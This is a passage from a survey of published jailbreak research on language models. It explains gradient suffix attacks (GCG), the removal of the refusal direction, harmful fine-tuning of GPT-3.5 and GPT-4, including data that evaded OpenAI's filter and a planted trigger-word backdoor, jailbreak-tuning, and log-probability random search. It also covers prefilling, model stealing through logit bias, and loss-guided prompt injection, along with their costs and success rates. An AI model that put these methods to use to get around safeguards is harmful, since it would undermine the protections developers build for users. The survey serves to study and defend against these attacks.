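The same number of API calls would cost far more. At the yardstick price used earlier for a call with 500 tokens in and 500 out, 256,000 calls would cost $3,072. That overstates the cost, because GCG needs only the loss, not a full reply. An API might instead charge only for the request and suffix, which together averaged between 80 and 120 tokens in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues. At 100 tokens per call and $4 per million tokens, each suffix would still cost $102, about 28 times the rental price. A $1,000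 grant of credits would pay for nine suffixes.

As far as Michaelov and colleagues know, the APIs of the leading closed models don't return the probability of a reply that the user selects. A plain text reply gives the program almost no guidance, because early in a search nearly every candidate produces a refusal, and the refusals are much alike.

The suffixes that made GCG famous took more computing than this. To find one that worked on many requests and several models, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests on both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. With 500 steps and 512 candidates at each step, a single suffix could take up to 12.8 million evaluations. The actual number was lower because the program started with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

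### From Vicuna to ChatGPT

GCG worked very well on the models used in the search. When Zou and colleagues computed a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, they succeeded on 99% with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix computed for 25 requests worked on all of them with Vicuna and 88% with Llama 2. On 100 requests that the search hadn't used, it worked on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. The shared suffix worked more often than the individual ones on Llama 2, perhaps because a suffix that has to work on many requests can't depend on the wording of one.

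They then sent suffixes from open-weight models to five closed ones, with 388 new requests. All figures are percentages of requests that succeeded:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to open by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes computed on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
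| One suffix computed on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Success with any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the last row, which allows four attempts per request, as did the 79% for low-resource languages in the previous section. Google's PaLM 2 had eight chances to reply to each prompt, and one harmful reply counted as a success. The only single suffix that worked on more than half the requests with a closed model was the long joined one, on GPT-3.5. The joined suffix did worse than its parts on GPT-4, which often asked what the user meant. The paper's text gives slightly higher rates for the four attempts than its table does, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

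Testing the suffixes took at most 1,552 calls per model, with up to four attempts at each of 388 requests, and would cost about $19 per model at the yardstick price. Nearly all the computing took place on models that the researchers could run themselves, so a transfer attack appeals to somebody with a processor and a small API budget.

GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable of the five, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this was because of Vicuna's training data. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer better from a copy to its original than between unrelated models. If that explains the result, the 86.6% success rate against GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about closed models in general, and the 2.1% rate against Claude 2 may be due as much to its differences from Vicuna as to its safety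 training. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of GPT-4 and Claude and measuring whether the attacks improved.

One of their results complicates the explanation. Of the source models they tried, LLaMA models trained on Claude's replies produced the suffixes with the highest average success across a group of closed models. Because this is an average over several targets, it doesn't show whether such models are especially good for attacking Claude, but it suggests that data from ChatGPT wasn't the only thing that made a source model useful.

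Success on closed models rose over roughly the first half of the search's 500 steps, then declined while the loss on Vicuna and Guanaco continued to fall slowly. The later steps were fitting the suffix to quirks of those models. A researcher can't detect this from the loss, and needs some API calls to the target model to know when to stop.

### Suffixes that did not transfer

The word "universal" in the title of the GCG paper encouraged a belief that one suffix could break almost any chat model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this on 13 open-weight models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They ran three independent searches for new suffixes on each of the three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used. They measured a suffix's effect as the success rate with it minus the success rate without it, so that models that already answered harmful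 requests would not inflate the result.

The suffixes transferred to some models but on average had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Google's Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Those three belong to a group of six whose developers had used preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Computing the suffixes on models in this group didn't help much. Suffixes computed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Even when three suffixes were computed and tested on the same 13-billion-parameter model, the average gain was only 4 percentage points.

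These results don't refute the original measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of them, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used a stricter judge than the original paper's word matching, a more varied set of requests, and open-weight targets with stronger safety training. They also stopped each search after 24 hours, and some searches on the robust models that hadn't succeeded by then might have done so with more time. They claimed only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

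Their explanation of which models are weak rests on an experiment that required downloadable weights. They took the untuned version of Llama 2 and trained it on conversations with replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, without any preference optimization. The copy seemed as safe as the original when asked directly, giving harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets. But GCG broke it within a few steps, while the original resisted. Vicuna had also been trained on another model's replies, so the 99% success rate against it in the GCG paper was a poor guide to how hard a carefully trained model would be to attack.

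Meade and colleagues put their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results in an appendix and explained why they drew few conclusions from them. OpenAI might have blocked the published suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders couldn't know what filters or hidden instructions OpenAI used with the models. Although the researchers had access to the closed models, they chose open ones so they would know what they were measuring.

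The study required a lot of computing by academic standards. Twelve source combinations with three searches each, at up to 24 hours per search, could take 864 hours of running time, and Meade and colleagues also tested other sources. They doubted that an average attacker would have as much computing power. This requirement limits their negative results, but it also weakens the alarming reading of the GCG paper, in which anyone with a modest computer can produce a suffix for any product.

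### Faster searches and transfer in 2026

Later work has made the search more efficient without changing what it requires. In each step of GCG, hundreds of candidates share the same request and differ only in the suffix, but a simple program processes the request again for each one. An ordinary cache avoids this by saving the model's intermediate results for the request, but it wastes memory by copying them for every candidate. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, keep one copy and expand it briefly, one layer of the model at a time.

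They tested this on 50 requests with two A100s and 64 candidates per step, an eighth of the usual number. GCG's running time fell from 228 to 146 minutes on Vicuna-7B and from 288 to 141 on Llama-3-8B. Peak memory on Vicuna was 27 gigabytes, compared with 100 for the ordinary cache and 30 with no cache, so the saving there was large only relative to the ordinary cache. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has a much larger vocabulary, peak memory was 42 gigabytes with the new method and 66 with no cache, so a model's parameter count is only a rough guide to the hardware an attack needs.

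Searching more candidates still produces more jailbreaks, but the gain is small for the added time. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of candidates per step from 16 to 64, using the faster method on Llama-3-8B, the success rate rose from 50% to 62% and the time rose from 40 to 141 minutes.

Comparing GCG with attacks that only send prompts requires a common unit, since one evaluation inside GCG takes much less computation than one conversation with an attacker model. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, about $2NL$ for a forward pass of $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters, and added up the passes through the target, the attacker model and the judge. They gave each attack at most ten steps, with 128 candidates per step for GCG, so a full GCG run had 1,280 evaluations, 0.5% of the standard 256,000.

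On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. PAIR, in which one model writes prompts for another, needed 39 trillion, and a set of fixed templates needed 23 trillion. After all ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 73% of requests, PAIR on 97% and the templates on 94%. By these measures, even a researcher with the weights would have done better with an attack that didn't use gradients, though GCG is poorly suited to such a short run.

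Attacking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GCG cost 20 times as much as attacking the half-billion-parameter version. Most of the increase came from the model's size, since it has 14 times as many parameters and each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation. Only the rest came from its greater resistance. With the templates, attacking the larger model cost less than three times as much, partly because the cost of running the judge model doesn't depend on the target.

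Ehghaghi and colleagues also ran a small test of transfer, in which suffixes computed on one model succeeded against Qwen3-8B 15% of the time. Transfer does save attackers some computing, as they argue, but the success rate was far below the 50% they use as a threshold elsewhere. They identify the source model as an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model when describing the experiment, but as the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in the results. Qwen3-8B stood in for a closed model, although anyone can download it. The result adds to the evidence that GCG suffixes often transfer poorly between open-weight models, but it doesn't show whether they work on a commercial product in 2026.

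### Finding refusal inside the model

In a second line of white-box research, researchers examine a model's activations to find out how it represents refusal, then change those activations instead of searching for a prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

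At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers for every token, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues recorded these points for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and took the difference. The difference is a direction in the space, pointing from the typical harmless instruction to the typical harmful one. They repeated this for different layers and token positions and kept the direction that best controlled refusal in a separate test. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length one, they could remove it from an activation $x$ by computing

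$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^\top x)\,\hat{r},$$

which subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$ and leaves everything else unchanged.

Removing the direction throughout the models largely stopped them from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. The direction differed from model to model, but a single direction was enough in each of the 13. The researchers could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. The method needed no gradients or examples of harmful answers, both of which would be required to fine-tune a downloaded model to stop refusing.

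For comparison, finding a GCG suffix for one request to a model a tenth of that size costs about $3.60 at the hypothetical rental price. But a GCG suffix is text that an attacker can also send to a closed model such as ChatGPT, whereas editing Llama changes only that copy and any copies other people download from it.

After the edit, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points on the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

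How often the edited models gave harmful answers depended heavily on the testing rules. HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, requires each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. The edited Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 22.6% of 159 requests with this prompt and 79.9% without it. The rule makes sense for a closed product, whose users can't remove the prompt, but as Arditi and colleagues point out, it makes less sense for a downloaded model, because anyone who can edit the weights can also remove the prompt. Measured success rates for GCG also vary between tests. Its individually computed suffixes succeeded on 34.5% of requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat under HarmBench's rules, 56% in the original paper and 64% in the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues.

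The work on activations has been most useful for explaining jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues had only replies from closed models to support their account of why attacks succeed, whereas Arditi and colleagues could examine the activations of a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters while a suffix was working. For harmful requests, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and adding a random suffix of the same length changed little. An effective suffix suppressed this signal until the activations looked much like those for a harmless request. The parts of the model that contributed most to refusal also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix on one small model, so the result shows one way suffixes can work, and other suffixes and models may differ.

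Later research still uses the method but has qualified the claim of a single direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* left open whether the direction stands for refusal or for something like harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A developer could try to detect that representation, which would be missing if the model had failed to recognize the harm.

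*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals because the model lacks an ability, and refusals because the request is too vague. The directions for these kinds differ, though those for safety and content rules are more alike than the rest. Adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggests that all kinds of refusal share a core, with additions for each kind. Removing a direction leaves other components of refusal in place. A single direction can therefore switch much of a model's refusal on and off, but it doesn't fully describe how refusal works. Researchers still use single directions, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts them from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to study refusals of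 multiple-choice questions.

### What required the weights and what researchers chose

Calculating a gradient or editing an activation requires the model's parameters, unless the developer runs the calculation on request, which none of the ordinary services described earlier does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the PAIR attack, compares PAIR with GCG on a range of models but gives GCG results only for Vicuna and Llama 2, because the others were closed. More API credit would not have made the missing GCG results possible.

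The timing also fits an explanation based on access to model weights. Vicuna appeared at the end of March 2023 and GCG at the end of July, and the GCG paper already included Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released nine days before. But downloadable weights were not enough. Zou and colleagues report that earlier gradient attacks on safety-trained models had failed even with full access, and that GCG succeeded through a better search. Little of the attack was new, and they give two reasons why nobody had built it before. Researchers had focused on fooling text classifiers, where a string of nonsense proves little, and models had only recently become capable enough for harmful answers to be worth extracting.

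Zou and colleagues say they used Vicuna and Guanaco for their gradient-based attack, GCG, "largely for simplicity" and that other combinations would have worked. One technical reason to stay within the LLaMA family was that GCG can add up gradients from several models only if they divide text into the same tokens. Models built on LLaMA share its vocabulary, so Meta's release made it convenient to attack several of them at once. Meade and colleagues ran into the same restriction in 2024, when they couldn't combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2.

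Researchers' budgets determined the size of the models they studied. Anyone who could download the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat could download the 70-billion-parameter version on the same day and under the same license. GCG also runs on the larger model, given enough hardware, and under HarmBench's rules it succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 34.5% for the smaller one. Arditi and colleagues edited models of up to 72 billion parameters because their method needed little enough computation. For the slower job of tracing how a suffix works, they used the smallest of their 13 models.

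## Fine-tuning services and token probabilities

Some API features let researchers do more than send prompts and read replies. A fine-tuning service trains the developer's model further on examples that a customer uploads, and some APIs report the probability the model assigned to each token of its reply. Developers opened these features at known times and later restricted several of them, so comparing research before and after these changes can show roughly how much access mattered. The comparison is only rough because developers sometimes chose who attacked their models, and because researchers could try many of the same ideas on downloaded models.

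### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

A training example for a chat model consists of standing instructions $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the customer wants. Starting from the model's current parameters $\theta$, fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

This is almost the same loss that GCG minimizes, except that GCG leaves the parameters alone and changes the prompt.

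OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to its customers in August 2023, a month after Meta released Llama 2. About six weeks later, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported attacks on both models using the same data. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, going through the data five times. They then sent it 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share that received a 5:

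| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient new identity, with no harmful content | 87.3% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The starting rates differ slightly in the last two rows because those tests used different system prompts, but none was above 5.5%. Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama 2 took just five parameter updates.

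OpenAI was already screening its customers' training data, but its filter didn't stop any of these attacks. It accepted all 100 harmful examples, even though OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so OpenAI had a model that could have caught them. But GPT-4 and the other tools Qi and colleagues tried all passed the identity examples as harmless, so a filter built on any of them would have missed those.

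A developer can also intervene during training. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals with the 100 harmful examples, the rate for GPT-3.5 fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. OpenAI could add such examples to every customer's data, but Meta can't make people who download Llama do so. Testing the model after training is less reliable. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-3.5 to comply only when a request included three trigger words. The model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% without, so it would have seemed fairly safe to a developer who didn't know the trigger.

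This team needed no special access because they used the service that OpenAI sold to its customers. They told the company about their results before publishing them. On OpenAI's service they could choose only the number of passes through the data. On Llama 2, which they downloaded, they could also vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of examples per update. They found that larger updates based on fewer examples generally did more damage to safety, even when the data was harmless.

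Other researchers worked only with downloaded models. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, also published in October 2023, that they had removed nearly all refusals from Meta's largest chat model for less than $200, using one graphics processor. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so it needs far less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. Meta could not screen the researchers' data or close their account. Harmful fine-tuning appeared on open and closed models in the same month, soon after both became available, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI's service created this line of research.

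### GPT-4 and OpenAI's filter

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used fine-tuning to attack GPT-4 in November 2023. OpenAI had not yet made GPT-4 fine-tuning generally available, but the researchers had access through a red-teaming project with the company. For training data, they used an uncensored version of the open-weight Llama 2 70B to answer harmful requests, then removed the harmless answers by hand, leaving 340 examples. Before training, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of their 59 test requests, all four of them borderline cases such as an email promoting payday loans. After training, it gave harmful answers to 56, or 94.9%.

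Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the work would cost less than $245. This included $135 for writing the requests and $63 for fine-tuning, assuming that training GPT-4 would cost 30 times as much as training GPT-3.5. The trained model lost little of its general ability, even though the much weaker Llama 2 had written its training answers. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%. An attacker could therefore use a free model less capable than GPT-4 to write the answers.

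Zhan and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI, which began filtering some harmful training prompts. The researchers' examples still passed the filter when they wrote their paper. A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI now blocked that dataset. The team worked with FAR AI, a nonprofit research institute in California, and OpenAI gave them API credits for the study.

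OpenAI's filter also rejected the researchers' own sets of 10 and 100 harmful examples for training GPT-4, though it accepted the same sets for GPT-3.5. They therefore trained GPT-4 on harmless data. Training on 100 questions with safe answers raised the share of replies with the highest harmfulness score from 0.8% to 71.2%, and training on passages from books, followed by ordinary instructions, raised it to 80.8%. These results also depended on a prompting trick, which was to end each test request with the beginning of a compliant answer. GPT-4 without this training consistently refused such requests. Without the trick, the model trained on book passages and instructions gave the most harmful kind of reply only 3.5% of the time, so it would have looked safe in a simple test.

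The paper's abstract claims that 15 harmful examples can also remove GPT-4's core safeguards, but the experiment was much narrower. The researchers mixed 15 biased answers about Hillary Clinton with 2,269 harmless examples. After training, the model answered six of 20 questions about her negatively, up from one before. With 30 biased examples, all 20 answers were negative. This shows that a small amount of bad data can produce targeted misinformation, but not that 15 examples make GPT-4 answer dangerous requests in general.

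OpenAI imposed its restriction about a month after the attack was published, and researchers responded by changing the data they uploaded. According to later work by the same institute, Halawi and colleagues went further in 2024, teaching GPT-4 a cipher over four rounds of harmless training and then supplying the harmful examples in that cipher.

### Jailbreak-tuning

FAR.AI, as the institute is now called, extended the attack to three companies' models in July 2025. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, then three months old. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemini models through its cloud service Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. FAR.AI paid for the project from its unrestricted funds.

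In ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the training examples contain plain requests. Murphy and colleagues instead added a jailbreak to each harmful request, trained the model to comply when that jailbreak was present, and used the same jailbreak in testing. They drew on the two categories of jailbreak, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, that Wei and colleagues had proposed in 2023 based on chat replies. They also tried phrases that would not work as jailbreaks on their own, such as an instruction to answer in a certain style.

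The main experiments used 100 harmful examples, about 2% of each training set. This was roughly the largest share that consistently passed OpenAI's and Amazon's filters. Google didn't filter training data on Vertex AI. Murphy and colleagues scored replies to 60 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which uses a judge model to combine willingness and quality into a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (maximally useful). The score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

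Fine-tuning GPT-4o on plain harmful examples gave it a score of about 0.35. Adding a harmless style instruction to the examples and the test requests at least doubled the score. Training with competing-objectives jailbreaks was the most effective method on almost every model, with scores of 0.8 or more. None of the strong prompt-only attacks tested, including Best-of-N, reached 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on the other models. Access to fine-tuning allowed a stronger attack than access to replies alone, at least by this measure. The models mostly kept their general ability, although GPT-4.1 mini's MMLU score fell with every kind of fine-tuning.

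The jailbreaks that worked best as prompts alone tended to be the most harmful after fine-tuning, so researchers may be able to compare candidates cheaply through an ordinary API before paying to fine-tune a model. Murphy and colleagues caution that this pattern rests on few data points, because most of their jailbreaks had little effect on models that hadn't been fine-tuned.

Murphy and colleagues used open-weight models for the work that required many training runs. A job on a closed model took 1.5 to 4 hours and cost $50 on average, and cost limited their tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A job on an open-weight model took 15 minutes on H100 data-center processors. If each job used one H100 at a hypothetical $4 an hour, it would have cost $1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with four proportions of harmful data and five learning rates, or 20 combinations for each attack on each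 model. At these prices, 20 jobs would cost $1,000 on a closed model and $20 on an open one. They found that jailbreak-tuning had the largest advantage over training on plain harmful data when harmful examples were scarce, and that as few as 10 harmful examples in a set of 5,000 could almost entirely remove refusals.

### Why a probability guides a search better than a refusal

Attackers who automate the search for a prompt have to judge whether each change improved it. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts, and a change to the prompt doubles that rate. An attacker who sees only text would need about 120,000 replies to each version to distinguish the difference from chance. An attacker who sees the log probability of "Sure" can compare the versions with one call each, because the reported value rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. After 13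 doublings, the model would begin with "Sure" 82% of the time.

OpenAI began reporting token probabilities for its chat models in December 2023. Four months later, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used these probabilities to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. The three worked at EPFL, a Swiss university. They thanked Anthropic for free access to Claude and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program for API credits. Lin and colleagues later thanked the same OpenAI program for API credits for their work on FORCE.

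Their attack starts with a template written by hand, which contains the request $r$ and pushes the model toward a compliant opening. The program appends a suffix $s$ of 25 tokens. At each step it replaces a few neighboring tokens at a random position, which gives a new suffix $s'$, and keeps the change if

$$\log p(t_1 \mid r, s') > \log p(t_1 \mid r, s),$$

where $t_1$ is the first token of the opening they want. They call this random search. It takes up to 10,000 steps and needs no gradient, only one number per call. To save steps, they often began with a suffix that had worked on an easier request.

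OpenAI's API reported only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but the template could usually bring the wanted token into that list. Random variation in the reported probabilities caused more trouble, because it sometimes led the program to keep a change that hadn't helped. The probabilities varied even when the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with every setting fixed to prevent randomness.

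A full 10,000-step search would cost about $20 per request at the reference prices used earlier, assuming 500 input tokens and one output token per call. Fifty requests would cost about $1,000, as much as a standard grant of credits, though most searches probably ended much sooner.

On 50 harmful requests, the template alone worked 100% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the attack didn't need token probabilities for that model. On GPT-4 Turbo, the template worked 28% of the time, and random search from a good starting suffix raised this to 96%. A later version of the paper added GPT-4o. The original template never worked on it, but a new one worked 72% of the time alone and 100% with random search. GPT-4 judged all these replies, and Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even its top rating doesn't mean an answer would be useful to an attacker.

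The team used the same search on open-weight models, although it could have calculated their gradients. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. GCG, which used gradients but not the template, had succeeded 54% of the time on the same requests. The team preferred random search because it is simpler and uses less memory. Andriushchenko and Croce had also used it successfully in 2020 to attack image classifiers. The method was several years older than the API feature, and the team could apply it to GPT-4 once OpenAI reported token probabilities.

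The same group used model weights when doing so offered a clear advantage. In a 2024 competition, entrants had to find hidden trigger strings that switched off refusals in five versions of Llama 2. All five came from the same original model, so the researchers compared the numbers representing each token across the versions to find the tokens that had changed most. This cut the list of possible tokens from 32,001 to between 33 and 62 for four models and 480 for the fifth. They then ran random search on the shorter lists and won the competition.

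### What changed for Claude

Anthropic did not report token probabilities for Claude, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on it, even with free access. Instead, they tried suffixes they had found on GPT-4. With several attempts per request, these succeeded 100% of the time on Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% on Claude 3 Haiku and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but never on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus.

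They then used prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's API but not OpenAI's, which let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. An attacker could therefore write a compliant opening instead of searching for a prompt that produced one. With the template and a prefilled opening, the attack succeeded on all 50 requests with every Claude model they tested, including the two that had resisted the suffixes. Claude 2.1 was the hardest to attack, needing up to 100 attempts per request, and GPT-4 counted several of that model's failed replies as successes.

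Withholding token probabilities blocked one jailbreak method, but prefilling made a simpler one possible. Anyone running an open-weight model can also prefill its replies, because they control all of its input.

### Recovering part of a model through its API

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) described an attack that recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models from token probabilities. The attack was not a jailbreak, but it drew the clearest response from developers.

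At the end of its calculation for a prompt $p$, a language model has a list of $h$ numbers, written $g(p)$. It multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get a score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the model's width $h$. In the smallest version of LLaMA, for example, $l$ = 32,000 and $h$ = 4,096. Every list of scores is a combination of the $h$ columns of $W$, so an attacker who collects scores for more than $h$ different prompts will find only $h$ independent directions among them. The attacker can therefore learn $h$ by counting the directions. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, they got 2,047. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same data, except for an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

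Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens, an attacker could push them into the top five beside a reference token $R$. If the API then reported log-probabilities $y_i$ for one of the four and $y_R$ for the reference token, the difference between their original scores was

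$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

Each call revealed four scores in this way, and the attacker could repeat it until the list was complete.

Carlini and colleagues found the width of OpenAI's ada model, 1,024, for $1 and recovered its last layer for $4. For babbage, with a width of 2,048, the costs were $2 and $12. They spent between $200 and $800 to find the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the version. They estimated that recovering its last layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000 but did not do so.

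The researchers had OpenAI's permission before they started and attacked only the models it covered. OpenAI confirmed their results and asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also deleted the data they had extracted. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so this was only partly academic research. But Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time, which suggests that outsiders could find it without help.

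OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues proposed, among other defenses, stopping customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same call, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Such restrictions also affect legitimate users, such as researchers who use logit bias to control the form of a model's output.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that logit bias stopped affecting the log-probabilities OpenAI returned, and that this disabled two earlier search attacks, one by Sitawarin and colleagues and one by Hayase and colleagues. OpenAI probably made this change to prevent model theft. Random search still worked because it uses the log-probabilities without logit bias.

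In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining two options that together would have been even more useful to jailbreakers. On some of its models, one option, called echo, repeated the customer's prompt in the output, and the other reported the log-probability of each token. An attacker could have added a target reply to a harmful request and learned in one call the probability the model assigned to that reply, which is the quantity GCG tries to maximize.

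### Training loss as a substitute

A fine-tuning service can reveal a similar number. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets et al., 2025) used the loss that Google reported to customers who fine-tuned Gemini. The researchers submitted possible attack prompts as training inputs, each paired with the output they wanted. They set the learning rate so low that training hardly changed the model. The reported loss therefore approximated how improbable that output was under the original model after each prompt. A search program could then keep the prompts with the lowest loss, even though Google's ordinary text interface did not provide this score.

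The team used this method for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. They succeeded in 65% to 82% of cases on the Gemini models they tested. These aren't jailbreak success rates, because a prompt injection doesn't have to overcome a refusal, but a jailbreak search could use the same loss. Hiding the loss would hurt Google's customers, who use it to tell whether their training is working.

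### What the companies offer in 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026. Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. It will retire GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on October 23, 2026.

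The schedule doesn't mention attacks, and OpenAI published it 31 months after the first paper on harmful fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to researchers. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer guessed that the company wanted to save money. The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's main products. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user said that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 models to users of older models.

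Google and Anthropic appear to have kept some fine-tuning services. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote on its blog that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This is a brief statement from a vendor, and it doesn't specify which models customers could train. Anthropic's research credits don't cover fine-tuning, so academics would need other funding to attack Claude this way.

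Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives users the probability of a token they select. Researchers who need that number for every candidate prompt therefore have to use open-weight models or an indirect method such as Fun-tuning.

| OpenAI feature | Opened | Attack published | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | August 2023 | October 2023, by Qi and colleagues: about six weeks later | May 2026: closed to new customers, 31 months after the attack |
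| Fine-tuning of GPT-4 | By November 2023, for selected testers | November 2023, by Zhan and colleagues: during testing | December 2023: filter blocked the published dataset, about a month after the attack |
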